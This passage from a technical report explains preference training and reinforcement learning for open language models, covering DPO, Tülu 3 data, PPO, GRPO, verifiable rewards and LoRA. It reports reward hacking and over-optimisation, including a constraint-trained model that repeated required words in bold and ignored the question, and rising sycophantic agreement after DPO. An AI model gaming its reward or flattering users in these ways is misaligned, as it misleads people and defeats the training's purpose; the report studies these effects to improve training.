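The constant γ is the margin by which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one. The method leaves out the starting model because DPO trains a model's probabilities relative to that model, whereas a model generating text uses only its own. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Leaving out the starting model also cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%.

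Length normalisation was essential to SimPO. Without it, a Mistral 7B model's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5 to 11.9, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers.

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.0 to 40.3, and SimPO raised it to 44.7. But the GSM8K mathematics score fell from 68.7 to 49.8 with DPO and 50.7 with SimPO. Meng and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the choice of data and a mismatch in chat templates. Another possible cause is the loss, which depends only on the gap between the two responses. It can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood drops more. This could seriously hurt accuracy in mathematics, where a right and a wrong solution may differ by a single token. A variant called ORPO, which adds an SFT loss on the chosen response, kept GSM8K at 64.6 but reached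 only 28.5 on AlpacaEval 2.

### How the Tülu 3 team made its pairs

Most open groups had been using one dataset, UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, rated by an AI judge. Lambert and colleagues adapted its method and applied it to many more prompts.

For each prompt, the researchers picked four models at random from a pool of open and proprietary ones and collected a response from each. GPT-4o then rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and the program drew the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. If the four averages were 4.75, 4.5, 3.25 and 2, the first response could be paired with one that was almost as good or with one that was clearly bad.

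AI models made all of these comparisons, and the choice of judge made little difference. The team had five models rate responses to the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of ratings. The model trained on GPT-4o's ratings scored 57.3 on average, compared with 57.2 for Llama 3.1 405B's ratings and 56.6 for Llama 3.1 70B's. A group that wanted to avoid closed models could therefore use Llama as the judge with almost no loss in quality.

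For some prompts, one of the responses came from Tülu's own SFT model. Researchers call such responses on-policy data. Pairs written entirely by other models may contrast two answers that the model being trained would hardly ever give, so they do little to correct its mistakes. Adding on-policy responses gave a better average score than using other models' responses alone.

The final mix for the 8B model had 271,409 pairs:

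| Source of prompts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| SFT prompts, responses from other models | 96,911 |
| SFT prompts, one response on-policy | 19,444 |
| Older instructions with added constraints | 65,530 |
| UltraFeedback, cleaned | 41,635 |
| WildChat, including prompts with constraints | 27,999 |
| Persona prompts with precise instructions | 19,890 |

To make the persona pairs, GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to loosen one of its constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs, and answered the new version. That answer broke the original instruction, so it served as the rejected response. These pairs clearly improved IFEval scores. Similar persona pairs for mathematics and programming did not improve the skills they targeted, so the team left them out.

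The team also found that adding prompts raised scores on several tests. Making more pairs from the same prompts did not help. When the team expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by recombining its responses, the average score stayed about the same and scores on GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2 fell slightly. Prompts the model had not seen during SFT worked slightly better than repeated ones, although the best mix contained both.

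Strict checking of responses helped little. The team generated over 66,000 further pairs for prompts with added constraints, then used a program to keep only the 26,000 or so whose chosen response obeyed every constraint. The filtered set raised IFEval by one point but slightly reduced the average score, so the final mix used unfiltered pairs.

The final mixes raised the average score by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 points for the 70B model, compared with training on UltraFeedback alone. The team suspects that UltraFeedback helped the larger model less because weaker models had written most of the dataset's responses.

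### Comparing the algorithms

Lambert and colleagues chose their algorithm by training an early SFT model on UltraFeedback with several methods:

| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no preference training | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| Plain DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO with a reward model | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

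Only length-normalised DPO beat the starting model, but the comparison is weaker evidence for length normalisation than it looks. The winning run made one pass through the data. A run with three passes and otherwise identical settings scored 53.4, almost four points lower. The team ran plain DPO only with three passes, so plain DPO might have done better with one. The team also tried six combinations of settings for length-normalised DPO, but only one or two for each of the other methods.

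SimPO did poorly on the Tülu average, which covers mathematics, programming and factual knowledge as well as chat. Meng and colleagues found it better than DPO, but they based that conclusion on tests of chat. Their own GSM8K results suggest how a method can do well on chat and poorly on a broader average.

The Tülu 3 team later compared PPO and DPO more closely, using the same prompts for both. PPO's average score was slightly below DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. If each node had eight H100s, like those the team used for SFT, that is about 448 H100-hours against 32. The team had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and acknowledged that more work might have improved PPO. They chose DPO because each PPO run took about fourteen times as much compute, so they could try far fewer datasets and settings with it.

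The final DPO run took 80 H100-hours for the 8B model and 1,216 for the 70B. The team saved memory by computing the starting model's probabilities for every response in advance, since these don't change during training.

### Results and side effects

The table compares the Tülu 3 models before and after DPO. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. The 405B averages cover a slightly different set of tests.

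| Test | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 405B SFT | 405B DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 77.5 | 79.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 30.4 | 49.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 94.2 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 59.9 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 85.0 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 95.7 | 97.2 |
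| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.7 | 67.9 | – | – |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 87.7 | 85.5 |

Scores on AlpacaEval 2 improved most at every model size. For the 8B model, the test accounts for about 1.8 points of the 4.1-point rise in the average. A GPT-4 model judges AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4o rated the training pairs, so part of the gain may reflect preferences these closely related models share.

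This can't explain the gains in mathematics, where the tests compare a model's answer with a known one. DPO raised the 8B model's score by 8 points on GSM8K and more than 10 on MATH, bringing it roughly level with Meta's instruct version on both. Preference training therefore doesn't inevitably cause the losses in mathematics that Meng and colleagues saw. Tülu's larger and more varied dataset is one likely reason for the difference, since it reused many of the mathematics prompts from SFT. Even so, the 405B model lost 3.5 points on MATH.

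TruthfulQA scores, which had declined as the team added SFT data, rose by 9 points for the 8B model and 12 for the 70B. The team had removed TruthfulQA's questions from UltraFeedback before training, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gains.

Safety scores fell at all three sizes, by as much as 5.9 points. GPT-4o's ratings may have contributed, because harmlessness was not among the four qualities it rated. This report later discusses how much such scores indicate about a model's safeguards.

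Preference training can also change behaviour that standard tests don't cover. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B, a later model from the Allen Institute, sided with the user. The rate more than doubled after DPO, and the reinforcement learning that followed did not reverse the increase. Pairs that matched a strong model's response with a weak model's led to more of this agreement than pairs chosen by an AI judge.

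### DPO and reward models since Tülu 3

The Allen Institute used pairs of strong and weak responses because training the model to imitate strong ones had stopped improving it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that more SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B made the reasoning version of the model worse. The team then used the same kind of response as the chosen one in each pair and a much worse response from a smaller model as the rejected one, and DPO on these pairs improved the model. The method, called delta learning, assumes that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than how good either one is. It needs no judge to rank them, because the larger model's response is presumed to be better.

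The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same pairs on a mixture-of-experts model. At first, DPO made the model less accurate than it was after SFT, though the recipe did not have this effect on a model that uses all its weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts training normally includes adjustments that spread tokens evenly among the experts, and the team had set these for the higher learning rates of earlier stages. When the team switched them off, DPO improved the model's responses and preserved its reasoning.

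DPO was still common enough in October 2026 that Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) included it in what they considered a realistic training pipeline in *WildTrace*. To test whether outsiders could detect which examples a model had trained on, they trained Olmo 3 7B with SFT, then DPO on 260,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning.

Other groups have gone back to reward models, which has become easier partly because they can now download one that someone else has trained. Several of these are based on Llama. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B to train models from the Gemma and Qwen families, and its Qwen3 4B model reached 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2. Llama 3.1 thus still helps train newer models that don't start from its weights.

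The most detailed recent example is Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, so it is evidence about open post-training in general and not about Llama. After SFT and six stages of reinforcement learning on particular skills, the team used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to improve open-ended answers. They chose this over DPO so that the training signal would apply to the model's current responses. They put this stage last because a learned reward is easy to exploit, and they reduced the reward for overlong answers.

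Most of the problems came from the choice of prompts. The team took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and ignored its responses and human preferences. Training on the unfiltered set made the model worse at programming and following instructions, so the team removed faulty examples, leaving 75,815 prompts. Prompts from another public set, HelpSteer3, covered more kinds of task, but the reward model could not score the answers reliably, and scientific reasoning got worse. Prompts with complex instructions had the same problem.

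With the filtered prompts, the model's win rate on the hard questions in Arena-Hard v2, a chat test with an AI judge, rose from 83.1% to 89.1%. Its win rate on creative writing rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, still below the 60.3% achieved by the version that GLM's own developers post-trained. The other scores the team tracked during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. Chang and colleagues report no DPO run from the same checkpoint, so it is unclear whether DPO could have produced similar gains with less compute.

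## Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers

Training against a reward model risks reward hacking, but for some tasks a short program can check the answer instead. If the answer to a word problem is 84, the program finds the final number in the response and compares it with 84. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts and rewards those that pass such a check. The Tülu 3 team coined the name in 2024 and made RLVR the last stage of their recipe, after SFT and DPO.

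### The training loop

Each round of training starts with a batch of prompts. The model writes one or more responses to each, picking tokens partly at random so that its attempts differ. A program called a verifier checks every response and assigns a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make successful responses more likely and failed ones less likely. The next round uses the updated model, so the training data stays on-policy.

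Tülu 3's reward for a response y to a prompt x was:

v(x, y) = 10 if the answer is correct, 0 otherwise

Training maximised the average of:

v(x, y) − β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

This is the RLHF objective with the verifier's reward in place of the reward model's score, and p₀ is now the DPO model.

RLVR doesn't need worked solutions, only something to check the result against. But the reward doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the full reward of 10, and a sound solution gets nothing if the program fails to find the final answer in it.

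The Tülu 3 team used 29,946 prompts. Half were instructions with checkable constraints, and each type of constraint had its own checking function. The rest were 7,473 problems from GSM8K's training set and 7,500 from MATH's. The prompts therefore closely resembled the team's evaluation questions but did not duplicate them.

### PPO and the value model

The more surprising a success is, the more it should change the weights. A rare success gives much more information about what to change than another correct answer to a problem the model almost always solves. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is the reward minus the model's expected reward.

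Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets this expectation from a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the response so far. If it predicts 2.5 at some token and the response finally receives a reward of 10, the advantage at that token is roughly 7.5. The full calculation also uses the predictions at later tokens.

PPO also limits how far the model can move in one round. The program may update the weights several times using the same responses, so the model gradually becomes different from the one that wrote them. For each token, PPO divides the current probability by the probability at the time of writing, and it maximises:

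min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

Here "clip" keeps the ratio between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2, the advantage is 7.5 and the token has become 1.5 times as likely. The first product is 11.25 and the second is 9, so PPO uses 9. Making the token even more likely would not raise the result above 9, so the token stops affecting the weights. Tokens from failed responses likewise stop affecting the weights once their probability has dropped by 20%. The clip limits changes within a single round, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting model.

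The value model requires a lot of computing because it is typically about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, notes this and adds that the value model is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the end. The Tülu 3 team got the best results by starting the value model from a copy of their reward model. For Llama 3.1 405B, they saved computing by using a value model with only eight billion parameters, according to Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025).

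### GRPO and the group average

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that doesn't use a value model. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the expected reward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO also saves memory because it needs only the current model and the starting model, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) must keep a value model in memory as well.

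Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

mean reward = 2/8 = 0.25

advantage of each correct answer = 1 − 0.25 = +0.75

advantage of each wrong answer = 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when a response ends with the right answer, training reinforces any mistaken step as much as the good steps around it. GRPO otherwise uses PPO's clipped objective. If two of eight answers are correct, training pushes each correct answer up three times as strongly as it pushes each wrong answer down.

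The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.43 here, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. With Tülu 3's reward of 10, they would be the same, because the standard deviation would also be ten times larger. Dividing also gives extra weight to problems that the model rarely solves. A correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one out of eight, but 1 if four of the eight are correct.

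If all eight answers fail, the mean and every advantage are 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The advantages are also 0 if all eight succeed. This makes the choice of problems important, and it is one reason for taking many samples. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, eight tries will all fail 92% of the time, and 64 tries will all fail 53% of the time. DeepSeek took 64 samples per question.

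The original formula has another flaw, similar to the loss-averaging fault in SFT. It averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over the group, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer is penalized a tenth as much as each token in a 100-token wrong answer. As a result, the model can drift toward long answers. *OR Else* (2026) describes a later correction for this bias that uses fewer tokens.

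GRPO raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's 7B model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The rewards came from a learned reward model, but GRPO works with any source of scores, and most of the later work discussed here combines it with a verifier.

### What RLVR added to Tülu 3

The first Tülu 3 models used PPO. The table shows their scores before and after this stage.

| Test | 8B DPO | 8B RLVR | 70B DPO | 70B RLVR | 405B DPO | 405B RLVR |
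|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| HumanEval | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

The 8B model's gain of 3.3 points on GSM8K is its only gain clearly larger than the roughly two points that chance could produce. DPO had raised the same score by 8 points. The average over all the tests rose by 0.4 points for the 8B model and 0.1 for the 70B model, which barely changed on any test. The programming score stayed the same at both sizes, as expected, since the team gave no rewards for programming.

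RLVR raised the 405B model's MATH score by 7.4 points. Ai2 took this as a sign that RLVR helps larger models more, and noted that DeepSeek had found something similar with its R1 model. The evidence for this is fairly weak. DPO had lowered the 405B model's score by 3.5 points, so the final score was only 3.9 points above the one after SFT. Ai2 also trained the 405B model only on MATH problems, after finding that this worked better at that size than the mixed prompts it had used for the smaller models. The 70B model might also have gained more if it had been trained on MATH problems alone.

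That run needed 256 graphics processors, of which 16 generated responses and 240 trained the model. One round took nearly 35 minutes: about 550 seconds to generate responses, 25 to copy the updated weights across and 1,500 to train. The MATH score was still rising when the team reached the limit of their computing budget, so they stopped there and released the last version they had saved.

### Over-optimisation

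More training against a verifier does not always produce a better model. The Tülu 3 team repeated the 8B training with different values of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty. With a weaker penalty, the KL divergence from the DPO model grew and the average score across all tests tended to fall. This is over-optimisation, in which the model gets better at earning the reward and worse at things the reward does not measure. An arithmetic verifier does not reward clear writing or factual knowledge, so only the KL penalty protects them.

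The team also tried adding the reward model's score to the verifier's reward, but the results were noisier than with the verifier alone. A likely reason is that a verifier gives every wrong answer 0, while a reward model might give one wrong answer 1 point and a better-written wrong answer 4, so training would favour the second. Differences in wording among correct answers would also affect the weights.

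### Tülu 3.1

In February 2025 the institute released Tülu 3.1, a second version of its 8B model, trained from the same DPO model but with GRPO. The model's download page, Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3.1 8B*, lists 48 prompts per round with 16 responses each, or 768 responses per round. The published model comes from round 1,920. By then the model had generated about 1.5 million responses and gone through the prompts roughly three times.

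Eleven of the twelve scores were higher than in the PPO version, and the average rose by 1.5 points, compared with the 0.4 that PPO had added. GSM8K rose from 87.6 to 90.0, MATH from 43.7 to 47.8 and IFEval from 82.4 to 83.9. TruthfulQA, which the training did not target, rose from 55.0 to 59.9. Only safety fell, from 85.5 to 81.2, after already dropping from 93.1 at the SFT stage.

The team had also retuned other settings, so GRPO may not account for all of the improvement. Dropping the value model probably helped indirectly, by reducing the compute each experiment needed. Tülu 3.1 still scored far below Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on MATH, where Ai2 lists the Qwen model at 69.9.

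### Harder instructions and their side effects

Software can easily check many of the requirements people put in prompts, so these requirements suit RLVR well. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) developed this idea much further than Tülu 3 had. They suspected that models did well on IFEval because developers had trained them on its 25 types of constraint, so they wrote a new test, IFBench, with 58 other types. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question. Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval but only 28.9 on IFBench.

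The researchers then wrote 29 more constraint types for training, combined them with IFEval's, and trained Tülu's 8B DPO model with GRPO. A typical run took about a day on eight GPUs. Putting as many as five or six constraints in one prompt worked better than using fewer, even though neither test combines more than three. IFEval rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and IFBench from 25.5 to 44.6. The IFBench gain shows that much of the skill carried over to constraints the model had not practised.

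They also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts and constraints. Each DPO pair needed a response that met every constraint, which Tülu 3 70B produced for only 15% of the prompts and Llama 3.1 405B for 21%. Starting from the 8B DPO model, further DPO training gave an IFEval score of 79.7, slightly below where it started, while GRPO gave 89.7. On IFBench the gap was much smaller, with 29.3 for DPO and 30.6 for GRPO. GRPO's advantage was thus mostly on the types of constraint the model was trained on.

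The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, and a GPT-4.1 judge that disregarded the constraints rated its answers lower than before training. One prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and the answer had to include certain words, a minimum length and some highlighted text. The model did not address the flower shop question and instead wrote the required words in bold, over and over.

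As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues brought back the reward model that the Tülu 3 team had found unhelpful, but applied it only to responses that had already earned some reward from the verifier. Those responses gained 1 point if their reward model score was above 7, roughly the average, and lost half a point otherwise. A response therefore couldn't earn reward for good writing alone, and small differences in the reward model's score usually had no effect.

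| 8B model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| GRPO with verifier | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| GRPO with verifier and reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

This restored most of the chat score but lost about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. The two GRPO runs also differed in other settings, including the number of responses per prompt, so a better balance may be possible.

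RLVR can also start from a base model, with no SFT or DPO. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way reached 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench, almost the same as Qwen 2.5 7B with 87.8 and 53.7. In mathematics, by contrast, Qwen models have often gained more from RLVR than Llama models, for reasons discussed later in this report. Llama did better on IFBench when training started from the base model than from the DPO model, which may be because the base models could write much longer responses, including reasoning. But the models learned little besides following constraints. The Qwen version scored 15.3 on GSM8K and 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2.

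### Code, search and tools

Other tasks need other verifiers. For programming, *The Past Is Not Past* (2026) describes, in its review of reward designs, running the model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. Another language model can judge whether a response follows instructions that code cannot check, such as a request for a particular tone. *VerIF* (2025) used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, as the judge to train Tülu 3's SFT model. This allows training on more kinds of tasks, but the judge, like a reward model, can make mistakes that the model being trained learns to exploit.

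A model with a search tool writes a query, gets back some text and continues from there, so its response includes text it did not write. Training programs leave the retrieved tokens out when they update the weights, as *CriticSearch* (2025) explains, so that the model learns when and how to search rather than to imitate web pages.

Rewarding a search model only when its final answer exactly matches the reference may be a poor choice for small models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards on Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is a tenth the size of the smallest Llama 3.1. Two gave partial credit for words shared with the reference, using a measure called F1. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "Madame Marie Curie", the exact-match score is 0 and the F1 score is 0.8.

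Before training, the model got 9.2% of answers exactly right across seven tests. After training, it got between 27.1% and 30.7%, depending on the reward. The exact-match reward did worst in every repetition, even though the tests counted exact matches. The researchers propose a plausible explanation based on GRPO but have not established it. When a weak model fails all eight attempts, exact matching gives every answer the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that group. Partial credit still distinguishes near misses from nonsense.

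Tool use gives the verifier more to check, since a model can call the right tool with the wrong details. In *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one part of the reward depends on whether the tool call is in a valid format and another on whether it is correct. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trained models to operate Atlassian's workplace software. Its verifier compares the contents and order of the calls with what the task requires. This takes less than a second and doesn't involve contacting the real software. Speed matters because the verifier has to check every response in every round.

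An individual developer has applied the same approach to Llama. *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO-trained on search_plan_act* is the download page for the resulting model, which was trained on an artificial task using adapters (explained in the next section). The model has to search for facts, read and update records, link them and then declare that it has finished. The reward has separate parts for the outcome, for basing actions on retrieved facts and for stopping at the right time. The developer also tested reckless guessing, endless searching and never finishing, and reports that none of these strategies scored better than doing the task properly.

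## Training a small fraction of the weights

The Tülu 3 team updated all of the model's weights at every stage of training, which is called full fine-tuning. Many smaller groups don't have enough memory for this, since it takes roughly eight times as much as running the model. They usually train an adapter instead, a small set of extra numbers that modifies the effect of the released weights without changing them.

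### The memory arithmetic

Running Llama 3.1 8B requires little more memory than the 16 GB its weights occupy. Training also requires storing several numbers for every weight. One is the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a change in that weight. Adam, the usual optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into updates), also keeps running averages of each gradient and of its square. Many updates are too small to change a weight stored as a 16-bit number, so the program normally keeps a more precise copy of the weights too.

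| Stored for each weight | Bytes | For 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Precise copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Average gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Average squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so it can easily run this model but can't train it this way. The 70B model would need about 1,120 GB, or at least 14 H100s. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) gives a similar figure for a 7B model, over 100 GB. Optimisers that store the two averages in 8 bits would save 48 GB on the 8B model. But the table leaves out the activations, which the program must hold in memory until it has computed the gradients.

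### LoRA and QLoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, replaces a weight matrix W with:

W' = W + (α/r) BA

W stays frozen, and training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, while A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The developer chooses r, the rank, and α, a constant that sets how strongly the adapter acts. With a rank of 16:

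full matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers

adapter: (4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8%

The product BA has the same shape as W, so the adapter can alter every weight in the matrix, though not independently. Each row of BA is a combination of the same 16 rows of A. LoRA's developers hypothesized that the changes a model needs for a new task are simple enough to fit this form. When training starts, A contains random numbers and B contains zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as before.

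Frozen weights don't need stored gradients, optimizer averages or higher-precision copies. Rank-16 adapters on all the matrices in Llama 3.1 8B's layers contain about 42 million numbers. At 16 bytes each, they add only 0.7 GB to the 16 GB of frozen weights. Activations can add much more. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) measured almost 9 GB of extra working memory when they trained this model with GRPO on four responses at a time. They estimated that this run would not fit on a 24 GB graphics card, however small the adapter.

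LoRA also reduces the computation. For each matrix, full fine-tuning does three calculations of about the same size: one to produce the output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers and one to find the matrix's own gradient. LoRA replaces the last with much smaller calculations for B and A, so it needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025. But Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that with standard software and a fixed batch size, LoRA tended to run more slowly than full fine-tuning.

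A trained rank-16 adapter for the 8B model takes up about 84 megabytes. Its owner can add BA to W permanently, and the model then runs at its normal speed. Keeping the adapter separate lets one server hold a single copy of Llama and apply a different adapter for each user.

QLoRA, a 2023 version of LoRA, stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each, which cuts them from 16 GB to about 4 GB. It converts them back to 16 bits for calculations and keeps the adapter in higher precision throughout. Its developers reported that it matched full fine-tuning on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, for the original Llama models from 7B to 65B. But the Tülu 2 team found that QLoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on the team's data for all three sizes of Llama 2, as Biderman and colleagues recount.

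### Thinking Machines' experiments

In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 models on the Tülu 3 data. They also used Qwen3 models and OpenThoughts3, a collection of long reasoning examples. They compared full fine-tuning with adapters of ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. For SFT, they measured loss because test scores are noisier.

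With high-rank adapters, the loss fell along almost the same curve as with full fine-tuning. With low-rank adapters, it followed this curve at first and then fell more slowly, and the slowdown came sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines attributes the slowdown to capacity. Once the dataset contains more information than the adapter can store, further examples improve the model less.

Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A formula fitted to results from 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a ratio of 9.8, though the best ratio seemed closer to 15 in very short runs. Someone repeating Tülu 3 8B's SFT with LoRA would therefore raise the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Anyone who kept the original rate would train the adapter too slowly and might wrongly blame LoRA. Thinking Machines has no theory that explains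 the factor of ten.

When trained on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and raising the rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so the widening gap may rarely matter in practice.

The choice of which matrices to adapt can matter more than the number of weights trained. Each layer of Llama has attention matrices, which bring in information from other tokens, and MLP matrices, which process each token separately and contain most of the weights. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only attention. On Llama 3.1 8B, Thinking Machines found that attention adapters of rank 256, with 250 million trainable weights, did clearly worse than MLP adapters of rank 128, with 240 million. Adapting both kinds was no better than adapting the MLP matrices alone.

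### Why reinforcement learning needs so little capacity

Thinking Machines trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and MATH problems with a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO. They used Llama because Qwen's pretraining had included data that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning has taught the model. LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning even at rank 1, within the noise of the runs, and it worked over a wider range of learning rates.

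They had expected this result from a simple count of information. A verifier marks a response right or wrong, which conveys at most one bit, however long the response is. For the MATH run:

10,000 problems × 32 responses × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about three million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits to learn in the MATH run. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits per parameter, so the adapter has even more room than that. Counting bits the same way gives at most about 1.5 million for all of Tülu 3.1's GRPO training. SFT data is much denser, at around one bit per token, so 320 example responses of 1,000 tokens each could contain as much information as the entire MATH run.

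The count is an upper limit, and the true amount may be far smaller. The argument also shows only that the adapter has enough room, not that training will find good values for it. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence, and their results agree with an older test on the original Llama 7B. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that in that test, PPO with LoRA matched or slightly beat PPO on all the weights.

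### Where adapters fell short

A year before Thinking Machines published its results, Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA "substantially underperforms" full fine-tuning at the ranks people usually choose. They trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics with ranks of 16, 64 and 256 and, like Thinking Machines, searched for the best learning rates. In continued pretraining, which the next section discusses, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at every rank.

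With instruction data, higher ranks scored better. After four passes over a dataset of programming questions and answers, rank 16 scored 35.8% on HumanEval and rank 64 scored 41.7%. Rank 256 scored 49.8%, about the same as the best result from full fine-tuning (49.7%). The differences were smaller in mathematics, where rank 64 scored 62.4% on GSM8K, rank 256 scored 63.4% and full fine-tuning scored 64.2%.

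Much of this agrees with *LoRA Without Regret*. Both teams found that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning on very large datasets, that it needs a learning rate about ten times higher, and that adapting only attention is a mistake. Both also found that high ranks can match full fine-tuning on typical instruction data. When Biderman and colleagues trained on the Tülu 2 mix, even their lower ranks matched it on chat, GSM8K and MMLU.

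The programming results for ranks 16 and 64 are hard to reconcile with the adapters' estimated capacity. Rank-64 adapters for Llama 2 7B contain about 160 million numbers, which could store 320 million bits at two bits each. The programming dataset had 73 million tokens, or roughly 73 million bits. Rank 64 should therefore have had ample capacity, yet it scored eight points below full fine-tuning.

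One possible reason for the disagreement is that Thinking Machines compared losses, while Biderman and colleagues compared test scores. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, reports in *Practical LoRA Research* (2025) that small differences in loss can accompany large differences in performance. The teams also disagree about α. Biderman and colleagues set it to twice the rank and found that, at rank 256, an α of 512 worked better than an α of 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines kept α at 32 and could not improve on it.

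Small gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning may also go unnoticed. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes an earlier comparison that repeated each run with 10 to 20 random seeds and chose the final models on separate data. LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. Two single runs could differ by that much by chance, so a study without many repetitions might easily report a tie.

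### Equal scores, different models

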